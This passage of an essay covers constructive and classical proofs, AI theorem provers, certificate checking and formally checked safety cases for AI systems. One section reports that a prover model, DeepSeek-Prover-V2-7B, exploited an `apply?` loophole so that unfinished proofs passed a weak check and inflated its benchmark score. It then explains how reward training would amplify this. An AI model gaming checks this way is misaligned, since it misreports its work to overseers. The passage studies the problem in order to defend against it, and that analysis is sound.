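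The engineer can also get a result between a full rate and the finite version. The engineer first guesses that the readings are steady from term 0 onward. Whenever the readings fall more than 0.1 below their value at the guessed term, the engineer changes the guess to the current term. Each change requires a further drop of more than 0.1, so there can be at most nine changes. The final guess is correct, but the engineer may never know that it is final.

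Kohlenbach and Safarik (2014), in *Fluctuations, effective learnability and metastability*, connect these results to the amount of classical reasoning in a proof. In general, only proofs that are close to constructive yield a full rate. Proofs that use a limited amount of excluded middle yield a guessing procedure with a bound on how many times it changes its guess, and fully classical proofs still yield bounds for finite windows. Neri and Powell (2022), in *A computational study of a class of recursive inequalities*, study a family of inequalities that often appear in convergence proofs. They work out when a computable rate is possible and give finite-window bounds for the cases where it is not.

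When a convergence theorem is flagged, a reviewer can ask its author how long the system has to stay steady. If the answer is definite, a bound like 45 or 511 may be enough.

### The dispute over whether constructive proofs are better

Paulson thinks that many people ask for constructive proofs without a good reason. He complains of decades of excellent papers marred by empty claims about being constructive, and of researchers who criticise related work simply because it is classical. Brouwer rejected excluded middle because he thought that a mathematical statement becomes true only when somebody proves it. Paulson argues that most computer scientists who work with constructive type theory have dropped that view but still reject excluded middle.

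Paulson objects to requiring that every step leading to a particular object be constructive, but not to asking for the object itself. He accepts that the requirement is sometimes useful. In synthetic computability theory, for example, every function is computable from the start, so proofs can avoid mentioning Turing machines.

Constructivists have several replies. *What can we mean?* (Restall, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Robert Harper, who considers constructive logic more expressive because it separates affirming a statement from showing that nobody can refute it, which classical mathematicians treat as the same. Constructive theorems also hold in more settings, such as the toposes used for synthetic differential geometry.

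Working constructively can also reveal which information a calculation needs. Classically, every bounded set of real numbers with at least one member has a least upper bound. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the constructive version also requires that one can compute the distance from any real number to the set. A classical mathematician has no reason to state this condition, because every such set meets it classically, but someone who has to calculate the bound would want to know about it.

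Much of this disagreement is about whether a constructive proof is worth the effort. Paulson and Harper can disagree about that even if they agree about what such a proof contains. Restall compares the choice to the one between criminal and civil courts, which require different standards of evidence for different purposes. On this view, a reviewer should pick the standard that suits the use. For an "always" claim, I think Paulson is right that insisting on a constructive proof gains the user nothing.

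The two sides also disagree about facts. Paulson writes that all total functions are continuous in Errett Bishop's constructive analysis, but that is true of Brouwer's mathematics, not Bishop's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that every theorem of Bishop-style mathematics is also true classically, and classical mathematics has discontinuous functions. Bishop's methods can neither prove that a discontinuous function exists nor rule one out.

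Whether a constructive proof deserves more trust depends on the axioms. In arithmetic, avoiding excluded middle gives no extra protection against contradiction. Restall points out that even a strict constructivist can accept the theorems of classical arithmetic by reading "there is" as "it is impossible that there is none". In set theory, a proof in CZF assumes much less than a proof in ZF, so someone who doubts ZF has a reason to prefer the CZF proof. A proof in IZF offers no such advantage.

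A constructive proof from an untrusted author needs the same independent checks as a classical one, because avoiding excluded middle does not protect against soundness bugs in the proof checker's kernel.

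## What checking and constructivity cost in proof search

An AI prover may make thousands of attempts before one succeeds, so strict checks that add even a little time to each attempt can slow the search. Banning classical reasoning also removes some of the tools that find proofs fastest. Developers therefore have a reason to relax both during a search, and an auditor needs to know which checks or restrictions they relaxed.

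### What the fastest tools give up

Native evaluation speeds up long calculations but adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base. Strong automation can instead produce proofs that give no witness. The tactic `grind` always proves a statement by contradiction, as Brasca and Clemente point out, so its proof that an alarm sounded in some minute need not identify the minute. Classical lemmas have the same effect. A prover that can use all of Mathlib has more ways to finish a proof, but some of Mathlib's lemmas supply objects that no program can compute.

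A search can also recover a missing number, but with a larger trusted base. Grothendieck's constant measures the gap between certain hard optimisation problems and an easier approximation to them. In the 1970s Krivine proved that it is at most about 1.782. A 2011 proof showed that the constant is strictly smaller than Krivine's bound, but did not quantify the difference. Li, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement*, first derived a figure of about 10⁻³² from that proof. AI agents then tightened its intermediate estimates one by one and raised the figure to 10⁻¹⁷. Other researchers have since lowered the bound much further, to 1.7799.

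Lean is slow at high-precision arithmetic, so the agents' Lean file states its numerical estimates as named axioms. Arb, a program that computes intervals guaranteed to contain the true value, confirms each estimate. An evaluator accepts a change only if Lean verifies the proof from the permitted assumptions and the numerical checks pass. Anyone who relies on the result has to trust Lean, Arb and some background facts that the file assumes. But the names make these assumptions easy to find, and a sceptic can recompute any numerical estimate.

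Checking also helped the search. Starting from the same point, the full system reduced a key error constant by a factor of 400,000, while one-shot attempts with no feedback from the checks reduced it by a factor of 14 within a comparable budget. Li and colleagues ran each version only once, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but the difference is large.

### Letting the search run freely and checking a certificate

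The usual way to combine fast search with a small trusted base is to let the search program use any method, as long as it produces a certificate that a small checker can confirm. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 takes trial and error, but checking the certificate 83 × 97 takes only one multiplication. Lean works this way, using tactics to search for proofs and a small kernel to check them.

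Many automated provers were not built to produce certificates. Vampire, a leading prover for first-order logic, is a large program, and people regularly find bugs in it. Petković Komel, Rawson and Suda (2025, *Case Study*) extended it to output its proofs in a form that Dedukti, a small checker, can check. They had to record details that Vampire normally ignores. For example, Vampire treats a = b and b = a as the same equation, but a Dedukti proof must include a step each time the two sides are swapped.

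The certificates usually took little computation to produce and check. Under the same limit on computation, Vampire proved 7,839 problems without recording the extra details and five fewer with them. Writing the certificate added an average of 24.5 per cent to the work of finding the proof, but for three problems the overhead was almost 100-fold. Dedukti accepted every certificate, taking 0.006 seconds for the median one and about 43 minutes for the largest, which accounted for more than a third of the total checking time.

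Certificates can also take up a lot of space. *Dedukti* (2023) reports a test with another prover, Zenon Modulo, on 9,994 statements from software verification. The certificates came to 595 MB after compression, or about 60 KB each.

A user still has to trust the checker and confirm that the certificate states the original problem correctly. Vampire's certificates also had gaps where the new code could not yet translate a step. The code asserted such steps without proof and made Dedukti print a warning. These steps included contradictions found by a separate solver that Vampire calls for part of the work. If Dedukti accepts a certificate with warnings, the steps behind those warnings are still unproved.

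A certificate doesn't contain a missing witness either. Vampire starts from the statement's negation and derives a contradiction. The main steps of that derivation are constructive in Dedukti's form, so they show constructively that the statement cannot be false. Concluding from this that the statement is true is the classical step.

### The price of a stricter review

A kernel check covers only the proof, so AI provers need other checks. Lwin (2026) measured the overhead of some of these in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*. In Lwin's system, one AI agent writes the proof. A second session, which cannot see the first one's transcript, then recompiles the proof and looks for weakened statements, redefined names and unsupported assumptions.

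The system solved all 672 problems in a version of PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. It cost $4.72 per problem on average, including $1.20 for the reviewer. The reviewer accepted 662 of the proofs in the first round. Lwin cautions that the reviewer comes from the same family of models as the prover, so the two may make the same mistakes.

Fewer proofs counted as successes when the permitted axioms were limited. On 100 software verification tasks, Lwin's system met the benchmark's rules on every task with each of five combinations of model and effort setting. But only 88 to 96 of the proofs, depending on the combination, used only Lean's three standard axioms. The other axioms came from lemmas already in the software projects, some unfinished and some proved by native evaluation, and were not added by the agents.

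Twelve tasks could inherit an axiom in this way. Claude Opus 5, at a high effort setting, met the stricter rule on 96 tasks, so it must have avoided the problem lemmas in at least eight of the twelve. That run used Lwin's system and cost $111. Without the system, the same model cost $135 and met the stricter rule on 89 tasks. With Claude Fable 5, the system raised the cost from $157 to $350 without increasing the number of proofs that met the rule. Lwin did not repeat the runs, and they had different limits on attempts, so they don't give a reliable price for avoiding an axiom.

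### Constructive and classical proofs in Mathlib

*Geometric Measurements of the Axiom of Choice in Neural Proof Embeddings* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) compared how an automated prover does on theorems with constructive proofs and on theorems with classical ones. The study divided Mathlib's 471,260 declarations into 171,522 classical ones, whose recorded proofs depend on choice, and 299,738 constructive ones. Gonzalez's trace of Lean and Mathlib had found 324,808 theorems that depend on choice, almost twice as many. Different versions and counting rules may explain part of the gap, but Mendoza-Smith's method may also have missed some dependencies, such as those that come only from a theorem's statement.

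The study also measured each classical declaration's distance from choice, the length of the shortest chain of dependencies to the axiom. In the earlier example, `limit_exists` uses choice directly, so its distance is 1. `safe_limit` uses `limit_exists`, so its distance is 2.

Mendoza-Smith then trained a small neural network to fill in missing tactic names in constructive proofs, and used it to score how unusual other proofs were. Given one constructive proof and one classical proof at distance 2, the classical one scored as more unusual 84.7 per cent of the time. At distance 9 or more the figure was 50.7 per cent, about the same as chance. Removing obvious signs such as the tactic `by_contra` lowered the figure at distance 2 to 75.4 per cent, so these signs explain only part of the difference.

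For the prover test, Mendoza-Smith replaced the proofs of 251 theorems with the tactic `aesop`, which searches for a proof using a fixed set of rules, and gave it 60 seconds per theorem. In a second test, a neural prover called ReProver suggested eight first steps, and `aesop` tried to finish the proof after each one.

| Recorded proof | Theorems | Solved by `aesop` | Solved with ReProver's help |
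|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive | 50 | 10 (20%) | 11 (22%) |
| Classical, distance 2 | 47 | 0 | 2 (4.3%) |
| Classical, distance 3–4 | 55 | 2 (3.6%) | 3 (5.5%) |
| Classical, distance 5–6 | 51 | 0 | 2 (3.9%) |
| Classical, distance 7 or more | 48 | 1 (2.1%) | 2 (4.2%) |
| All classical | 201 | 3 (1.5%) | 9 (4.5%) |

The success rate was about 13 times higher for constructive theorems than for non-constructive ones with `aesop` alone, and about five times higher with ReProver's help. But the two groups contain different theorems, and the constructive ones may be easier. `aesop` could also use any method on either group, so the test does not measure how much harder proofs are to find without the axiom of choice.

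The results at large distances suggest that classical reasoning is not the main obstacle. A proof seven steps from the axiom usually only cites lemmas and looks constructive in style, yet `aesop` did no better on these theorems than on others that depend on choice. The rules available to `aesop` may also matter. It could not prove excluded middle until Mendoza-Smith gave it `Classical.em`, although another tactic proves it easily. Mendoza-Smith acknowledges that the test can't distinguish a real barrier from a gap in the rules.

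### Proving the same theorem both ways

A 2007 competition comes closer to a fair comparison. leanCoP is a small classical prover, unrelated to the Lean proof assistant. Its constructive counterpart, ileanCoP, uses the same search techniques, with extra bookkeeping to make sure each proof is constructive. *20 Years of leanCoP* (Otten, 2023) reports that on the same 300 problems, leanCoP proved 160 and ileanCoP proved 103.

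That is 36 per cent fewer, but not all of the gap is due to slower search. ileanCoP showed that nine of the problems have no constructive proof, and there may be others it did not identify. The result is also nearly 20 years old and is weak evidence about current AI provers.

Avoiding excluded middle can make a proof far longer. In *A lower bound for intuitionistic logic*, Hrubeš (2007) gives a series of formulas, built from "and", "or", "not" and "if", that have both classical and constructive proofs. The number of lines in any constructive proof grows exponentially with the length of the formula, while much shorter classical proofs exist. Hrubeš shows this by turning a short constructive proof into a small circuit for a task already known to require an exponentially large one.

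*A simplified lower bound for implicational logic* (2023) gives a simpler proof of this kind of bound for formulas whose only connective is "if". It notes that nobody has proved a comparable bound for ordinary classical proof systems, where the best known lower bound on the number of proof lines is only linear in the formula's length. *Exponential Gaps Between Intuitionistic Linear Extended Frege Systems* (2026) finds similar gaps between logics that place different limits on how a proof may use its assumptions.

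The exponential increase in proof length comes from removing the double negation in Glivenko's theorem. A user who can accept the double negation avoids this increase, because translating the short classical proof adds only a few lines for each step.

Hrubeš chose the formulas to be difficult, and ordinary mathematics may be much easier to make constructive. Brasca and Clemente's experience in Lean suggests that the main difficulty is often the library. A Mathlib theorem may have a one-line proof that cites two lemmas, each with its own one-line proof, and so on. If a lemma at the bottom uses choice, somebody has to repair its proof or rewrite the whole chain above it. Lean's automatic proofs that a recursive definition terminates sometimes used choice too, so Brasca and Clemente had to write those by hand. Some of the replacement proofs were much longer than the originals, but the two did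 not measure the total extra length or time.

Nobody appears to have measured how ruling out the axiom of choice affects a modern AI prover. A direct test would run the same prover on each statement twice, once with choice allowed and once with a checker that rejects it, and compare successes, time and proof length. The statements would have to be free of choice. The prover would also need a library with accidental uses of choice removed, or the test would mostly measure the effect of tactics like `omega` that introduce them.

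### When a weak check rewards bad proofs

A quick check can make a search look more successful than it is. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) tested a tree search in which a language model proposes intermediate goals and attempts full proofs based on them. The search spends more time on branches that earn higher rewards. The reward combines a model's rating of each goal with the share of proof attempts that compile and pass a scan for `sorry`.

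Vamshi and Yang then ran `#print axioms` on every successful proof from three provers on four benchmarks. They found no hidden `sorryAx` in the successes of Goedel-Prover-V2-8B or Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's successes on PutnamBench were different:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit (of 659) | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
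| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

The model had found a loophole involving `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a useful lemma. In some circumstances `apply?` left a proof unfinished without Lean reporting a `sorry`, so the proof compiled and passed the scan. DeepSeek's report on the model had already described the problem.

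The audit changed which prover looked best. Using tree search, Goedel-Prover solved 26 problems when given 32 attempts at each, and 36 when given 128. DeepSeek's model had appeared to beat both scores but fell well behind once Vamshi and Yang removed the unfinished proofs.

With 128 attempts, the audit removed 43 per cent of the tree search's successes and 44 per cent of those from independent attempts. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the bad proofs to the search, which seems mainly to have found more proofs, both good and bad. The search did not train the models, so the experiment doesn't show how DeepSeek's model came to use the loophole.

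Training on the same check would make the problem worse. Suppose a prover makes 1,000 attempts at a hard problem, and the only one that passes uses a loophole. Training that rewards successful attempts then rewards only the loophole, and the prover becomes more likely to use it on the next problem. The risk is greatest on hard problems because they yield the fewest valid proofs to reward instead.

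Developers should therefore run at least an axiom check before rewarding a proof. Fast checking services make this practical during training. Schneidman, Xin and Cummins (2026) say in *Releasing AXLE* that Axiom Math used its own service to train new models. Developers can also run comparator on a random sample of the rewarded proofs without using its verdicts in training. If comparator starts rejecting a larger share of them, the prover has probably learned to exploit the faster check.

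### Scoring candidates by their axioms

A search can also use the axiom footprint as part of its score. FunSearch, a method from Google DeepMind, has a language model write programs and keeps the ones that score best when run. This works when a program can measure success, for example by counting the points in a set. But some mathematical objects can be proved to exist only with the axiom of choice or a similar principle, and no program can construct one to measure.

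*Axiom-Aware FunSearch for Non-Constructive Mathematics* proposes scoring theorems and proofs instead. A Lean evaluator bases the score on how far a proof has progressed, how many of the desired properties it covers, and which non-constructive principles it uses. These principles include choice, excluded middle and Zorn's lemma, a consequence of choice that mathematicians often use to show that a maximal object exists.

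The small prototype reconstructed proofs that every surjection has a right inverse. A surjection is a function that reaches every output. For example, if every department has at least one employee, the function from employees to their departments is a surjection. A right inverse picks one employee from each department. The axiom of choice is the assumption that allows all these picks for an arbitrary infinite collection of departments.

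The prototype had to use choice, and the paper claims no new theorems. This was a sensible first test because the correct footprint was known in advance, but it gives little evidence that the score leads a search to better proofs. A score that always penalised choice would have steered the prototype away from the only kind of proof available.

The score also needs more detail than `#print axioms` provides, because that command lists both excluded middle and Zorn's lemma only as choice. An evaluator should check the hypotheses too, or a prover could earn a perfect score by assuming excluded middle.

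### Choosing how much to check

A team can use every available shortcut while searching and save the stricter checks for the few proofs that somebody intends to use. For an existence claim, the team should decide before searching whether it needs a witness, because adding one later may require a different proof.

| Use | Speed | Trusted base | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Allow any tactic, native evaluation and outside software; use a fast check that includes the axioms | Accept a large one, but record every added axiom | Not required; note where classical steps enter |
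| Publication | Allow time to finish every `sorry`, replace native evaluation where possible and run comparator | Lean's three standard axioms and several kernels; name any outside calculation that remains | Flag classical steps, and supply a witness or bound wherever the paper says it gives one |
| High-stakes use | Accept a slower search, and repeat the checks when someone fixes a checker | A challenge file that people have read, several up-to-date kernels and no native evaluation | Require a witness, decision or bound wherever a person or program will need one |

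## Turning a safety argument into a checked derivation

In the payroll example, Lean could check how the access program combines its rules, but not whether the personnel department adds a rule when somebody leaves. Most safety arguments mix the two kinds of claim. A proof assistant can still check the whole derivation if the claims about the world go in as hypotheses:

1. State the top claim with its setting: which system, who will use it, for how long, and what counts as harm.
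2. Split it into sub-claims until each one either follows from others or rests directly on evidence.
3. Write the claims in a proof assistant and prove the top claim from the ones at the bottom.
4. Leave every premise as a named hypothesis, so that the theorem has the form "if these premises hold, the system is safe".
5. Check the theorem like any other from an untrusted author, and look for witnesses or decisions that it leaves out and somebody will need.

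### Splitting a claim about cyberattacks

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a safety case whose top claim is that deploying an AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. The safety case splits this into two claims, that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks.

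Writing the step in Lean shows that these two sub-claims are not enough. In the version below, a route is any way in which the system could lead to cyber harm:

```lean
theorem no_cyber_risk {Route : Type}
    (conventional novel unacceptable : Route → Prop)
    (no_uplift : ∀ r, conventional r → ¬ unacceptable r)
    (no_novel : ∀ r, novel r → ¬ unacceptable r)
    (complete : ∀ r, conventional r ∨ novel r) :
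    ∀ r, ¬ unacceptable r :=
  fun r => (complete r).elim (no_uplift r) (no_novel r)
```

The proof depends on the hypothesis `complete`, that every route is either a conventional attack or a novel one. This may be false. For example, an AI agent could delete a hospital's database by mistake, which would not be an attack of either kind.

A developer could prove `complete` without any evidence by defining "novel" as "not conventional", since the "or" then follows from excluded middle. This classical step is harmless here because the conclusion is that something never happens. But `no_novel` then also has to cover the deleted database, so the developer needs more evidence for it. If the security team plans to respond differently to the two kinds of attack, it also needs a way to tell them apart, which excluded middle doesn't provide.

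The conclusion is also weaker than the top claim because it rules out only routes that are unacceptable on their own. Ten routes that each add a 0.2 per cent chance of a major incident may be acceptable individually but unacceptable together.

### Assurance 2.0

Safety engineers were drawing arguments as trees of claims long before AI systems wrote proofs. In the claims-argument-evidence form, a claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. Evidence is a record of an observation or experiment, such as a test report. Each argument step goes from evidence to a claim or from sub-claims to a parent claim.

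In many of these trees the sub-claims only make the parent claim likely. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want the sub-claims to imply it wherever possible, because a deductive step leaves doubts "nowhere to hide". One of their examples concerns random testing, which engineers use to support reliability claims for some nuclear systems. The parent claim is that the testing process is sound, and it has three sub-claims:

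- The method for judging whether each result is correct is sound.
- The test procedure is sound.
- The software tested is the software that will run.

To make the step deductive, the engineer must add a side claim that nothing else could make the testing unsound, and that claim needs its own evidence. `complete` plays the same role in the Lean theorem.

Engineers often cannot justify a side claim early in a project, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding one that amounts to "something missing here" and leaving it unsupported as a reminder. This placeholder works much like `sorry`, but if it were written as a hypothesis, it would not appear in the axiom footprint.

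They also want the case to record doubts, which they call defeaters, and what the team did about each one. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence may not support the claim, and a rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. Suppose an engineer cites a report that the system passed 1,000 tests. Almost any system will eventually pass 1,000 tests if nobody counts the failures in between, so the report fits an unreliable system as well as a reliable one. The engineer has to replace the claim with the stronger claim that the system passed 1,000 tests in a row and failed no others, then check whether the report supports it.

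A kernel can check the steps from claim to claim, which removes one source of doubt, but it can't check the premises, and doubts about those add up. Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a fragment of the cyber case with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95 per cent confident in the fragment's conclusion, they needed about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. At 95 per cent each, confidence in the conclusion falls to about 70 per cent, and a complete safety case would have far more than seven components. These figures assume that the components are independent. Barrett and colleagues also note that separate lines of argument for the same claim might help.

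Proof assistants can also help organize the informal parts of an assurance case. *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2020) presents a language for writing assurance cases inside Isabelle. A claim can cite a theorem, a test report or a design document, and the author can mark the claim as assumed or defeated. Isabelle checks that each cited theorem exists, and rechecks the case when somebody edits it.

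They tried it on Tokeneer, a system that uses cards and fingerprints to control entry to a secure room. They proved three security properties for which the original documents gave only partly formal arguments, and found that the original specification lacked some conditions the proofs needed. But they say nobody can fully formalise an assurance case, because people still have to judge informally whether the formal model describes the real system.

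### A worked example with an explicit certificate

Suppose an AI system controls the heating and cooling of a storage tank. Let x be the tank's temperature minus its target, in degrees. Left alone, the tank drifts back towards the target, and the controller can push it either way by an amount u:

x' = −x + u, with |u| at most 0.5

Here x' is the rate of change of x in degrees per hour. The top claim is that the temperature always stays within 1 degree of the target, so |x| is at most 1.

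The proof uses x², which is at most 1 exactly when the tank is in range. Its rate of change is 2x · x', or −2x² + 2xu. On the boundary, x² is 1 and xu is at most 0.5, so the rate is at most −2 + 1 = −1. If the temperature ever left the range, there would be a last moment on the boundary before it did, and x² would have to be rising or level at that moment. But x² is always falling on the boundary, so the temperature never leaves the range.

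The function x² − 1 is called a barrier certificate. It is negative inside the range, zero on the boundary and positive outside. With Mathlib, Lean can check the boundary calculation in one line:

```lean
theorem boundary (x u : ℝ) (hx : x^2 = 1) (hu : u^2 ≤ 1/4) :
    2 * x * (-x + u) ≤ -1 := by nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - 2*u)]
```

The hint in square brackets is that (x − 2u)² is never negative, which gives 2xu ≤ x²/2 + 2u² ≤ 1. The theorem's footprint includes the axiom of choice because Mathlib's real numbers depend on it, but the certificate is fully explicit.

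The challenge file for the whole claim needs the premises too:

```lean
structure TankPremises (x u : ℝ → ℝ) (reading : ℝ) : Prop where
  model  : ∀ t : ℝ, 0 ≤ t → HasDerivAt x (-x t + u t) t
  input  : ∀ t : ℝ, 0 ≤ t → |u t| ≤ 1/2
  sensor : |reading - x 0| ≤ 1/10

theorem stays_in_range (x u : ℝ → ℝ) (reading : ℝ)
    (p : TankPremises x u reading) (start : |reading| ≤ 9/10) :
    ∀ t : ℝ, 0 ≤ t → |x t| ≤ 1 := sorry
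```

The condition `start` is different from the premises, because the control program can test it before switching on. The three premises are about the world:

| Premise | What it assumes | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| `model` | The tank follows the equation | If the tank drifts back at 0.4x instead of x, full heating takes it towards 1.25 degrees above the target |
| `input` | The push is never more than 0.5 | If the heater sticks at 1.5, a tank that starts at the target leaves the range after about 66 minutes |
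| `sensor` | The first reading is within 0.1 of the truth | If the sensor reads 0.9 when the true value is 1.2, the tank is out of range from the start |

The theorem does not depend on how the AI system chooses u. The controller could be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as something reliable, such as a limiter on the heater, enforces the bound.

### What changes if the proof shows only that a certificate exists

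Now suppose an AI system proves by contradiction that the tank has a certificate, without giving one. Every safe system has one in a weak sense. Define V(x) to be −1 if no permitted input can ever take the tank from x out of range, and 1 if one can. A tank that starts where V is −1 can never reach a point where V is 1. By excluded middle, V has a value everywhere, but the definition doesn't give a way to calculate it.

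This is enough to show that the temperature stays in range if the tank starts on the safe side of the certificate.

But an engineer can use x² − 1 to calculate how wrong the premises can be before the argument fails. Suppose sunlight adds an unplanned push of size w. On the boundary this adds at most 2w to the rate of change of x², so the rate is still negative whenever w is below 0.5. Or suppose the insulation is better than expected, so the tank drifts back at ax instead of x. The rate of change of x² on the boundary is then at most −2a + 1, which is negative whenever a is above 0.5. After any change to the tank, the engineer can redo the calculation in a minute, whereas with only the existence proof they would have to start again.

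The wording of the existence claim also affects whether a search is guaranteed to succeed. A program can decide whether a given polynomial with rational coefficients passes the boundary test, so if the AI system proves that some polynomial of this kind works, a search will eventually find one. A proof that some function works doesn't guarantee this, because there may be no such polynomial that works.

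### Which safety claims need a witness

The tank also illustrates other claims that a safety case might make:

| Claim | What the user needs from the proof | For the tank |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature never leaves the range | Nothing further | – |
| There is always a safe fallback | The fallback | Switch off both heating and cooling, so that u = 0 |
| Some threshold makes it safe to start | The number | A reading of at most 0.9 in either direction |
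| The temperature eventually settles to within 0.6 degrees | A time limit | 97 minutes |
| Every reading is either safe to start from or not | A test that a program can run | Compare the reading with 0.9 |

The time limit comes from the worst case, in which x starts at 1 and the heater runs at full power. The temperature then falls towards 0.5, and its distance from 0.5 shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1 in ln 5 hours, or about 97 minutes. If the guarantee were only "eventually", an operator would have no point at which to conclude that something had gone wrong.

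Missing fallbacks are especially easy to overlook. An AI system might prove that for every state there is a safe action, and a developer might then define the fallback controller from that proof:

```lean
noncomputable def fallback {State Action : Type}
    {isSafe : State → Action → Prop}
    (h : ∀ s, ∃ a, isSafe s a) (s : State) : Action :=
  Classical.choose (h s)
```

Lean accepts the definition and can prove that the chosen action is always safe, but it cannot run the controller. If there are only a few possible actions and a program can test each one, the developer can replace the choice with a search. Otherwise the proof has to supply the action.

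### World models and the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes this kind of argument for advanced AI systems in general. In the proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a probability bound showing that the system meets the specification in that model. For the tank, the world model is the equation with its bounds, the specification is |x| ≤ 1, and the verifier is Lean.

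They use "safety" more broadly than specialists in formal methods, who reserve it for claims that nothing bad ever happens. A specification in their sense can therefore include claims that need witnesses.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades world models from level 0 (no world model) to level 5 (the specification must hold in every possible world). At level 1, the model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, it is a set of cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited, and at level 4, somebody has proved that it agrees with the laws of physics. Specifications range from level 0 (no specification) to level 7, which would capture everything people want in every situation. Engineers already write good specifications for narrow tasks, such as keeping a robot from hitting things. It would be far harder to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, because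 whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it.

An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies:

- The model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee gets weaker where the model is less reliable.
- An AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably would itself need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible.
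- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

The first reply is correct, but the resulting guarantee can be very weak. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose a model of the tank has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong each minute. The guaranteed probability of safety is about 87 per cent after a day and practically zero after a year, even though the tank may be safe.

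The second reply shows that accurate prediction is possible, but not that people could audit the model that makes the predictions. A powerful AI system's knowledge of the world might be available only as a level 1 simulator. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that we may have to choose between a readable model of human behaviour and an accurate one, and suggest allowing for a range of possible behaviour instead of predicting it. This approach is sound, but a guarantee that covers everything people might do could rule out most useful systems.

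The third reply seems the strongest, because a named hypothesis is easier to challenge than an unstated one, whether or not anyone can show it is true.

Since 2024 the verifier has improved much more than the other two parts. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proofs were hard to produce even for fairly simple programs, but AI systems can now write them for widely used software. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) identify specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions as the current bottleneck. Clark Barrett, who co-wrote the proposal, now helps to run a startup that verifies software. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that somebody must still specify how an application should behave before an AI system can verify it.

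Progress on world models is slower. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still treats learned models that a verifier can analyse as a future goal, though it cites work that measures how far a learned model departs from the real dynamics. Yu's *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe to use. Errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions.

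Some of the new tools can support a single premise. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and its collaborators, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. This supports one of Bloomfield and Rushby's sub-claims, that the system tested is the system in use, but it gives no evidence that the reply is safe. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds, but generating replies with proofs takes about 72 times as much computing per graphics processor as ordinary use. The developers proved the protocol sound in Lean, but they do not promise that their paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

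### Proofs that 123 software libraries do not crash

Software is a good place to try such arguments because the "world" is mostly a computer whose behaviour people have already specified in detail. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026) gives the size of the result in the title *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*.

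The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any of them crashes it. Anthropic and its partner Theorem turned the expected outcome of each test into a formal specification. Claude then wrote proofs that the program meets the specification for every permitted input, and Rocq's kernel checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the claim and its setting:

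| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion |
| Coverage | 239 entry points, for every input under 64 MB |
| World model | A single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory |
| Not covered | Other entry points, other kinds of bug and anything outside the model |

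Users don't need a witness for the claim that no input causes a crash. But the claim, as described, has no time limit, so an operator worried about inputs that keep a program busy for hours would need another theorem. A program could also meet the specification and still return wrong answers. Most laptops and servers don't use RISC-V processors, so they run different compiled code.

Trying to prove the claim also exposed bugs that testing had missed for years. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists several, including a counter that could drop below zero and make a decompression program write outside its memory. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Claude patched bugs and proved the corrected versions safe, so those proofs do not cover unpatched versions. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes,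 along with the trusted components and the specifications it could not prove.

A proof about compiled code does not require trusting the compiler. Zellic and V12, two security companies, have produced such a proof for the more common x86 processors, covering a complete Linux program. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, adds that one model of the processor works for programs written in any programming language.

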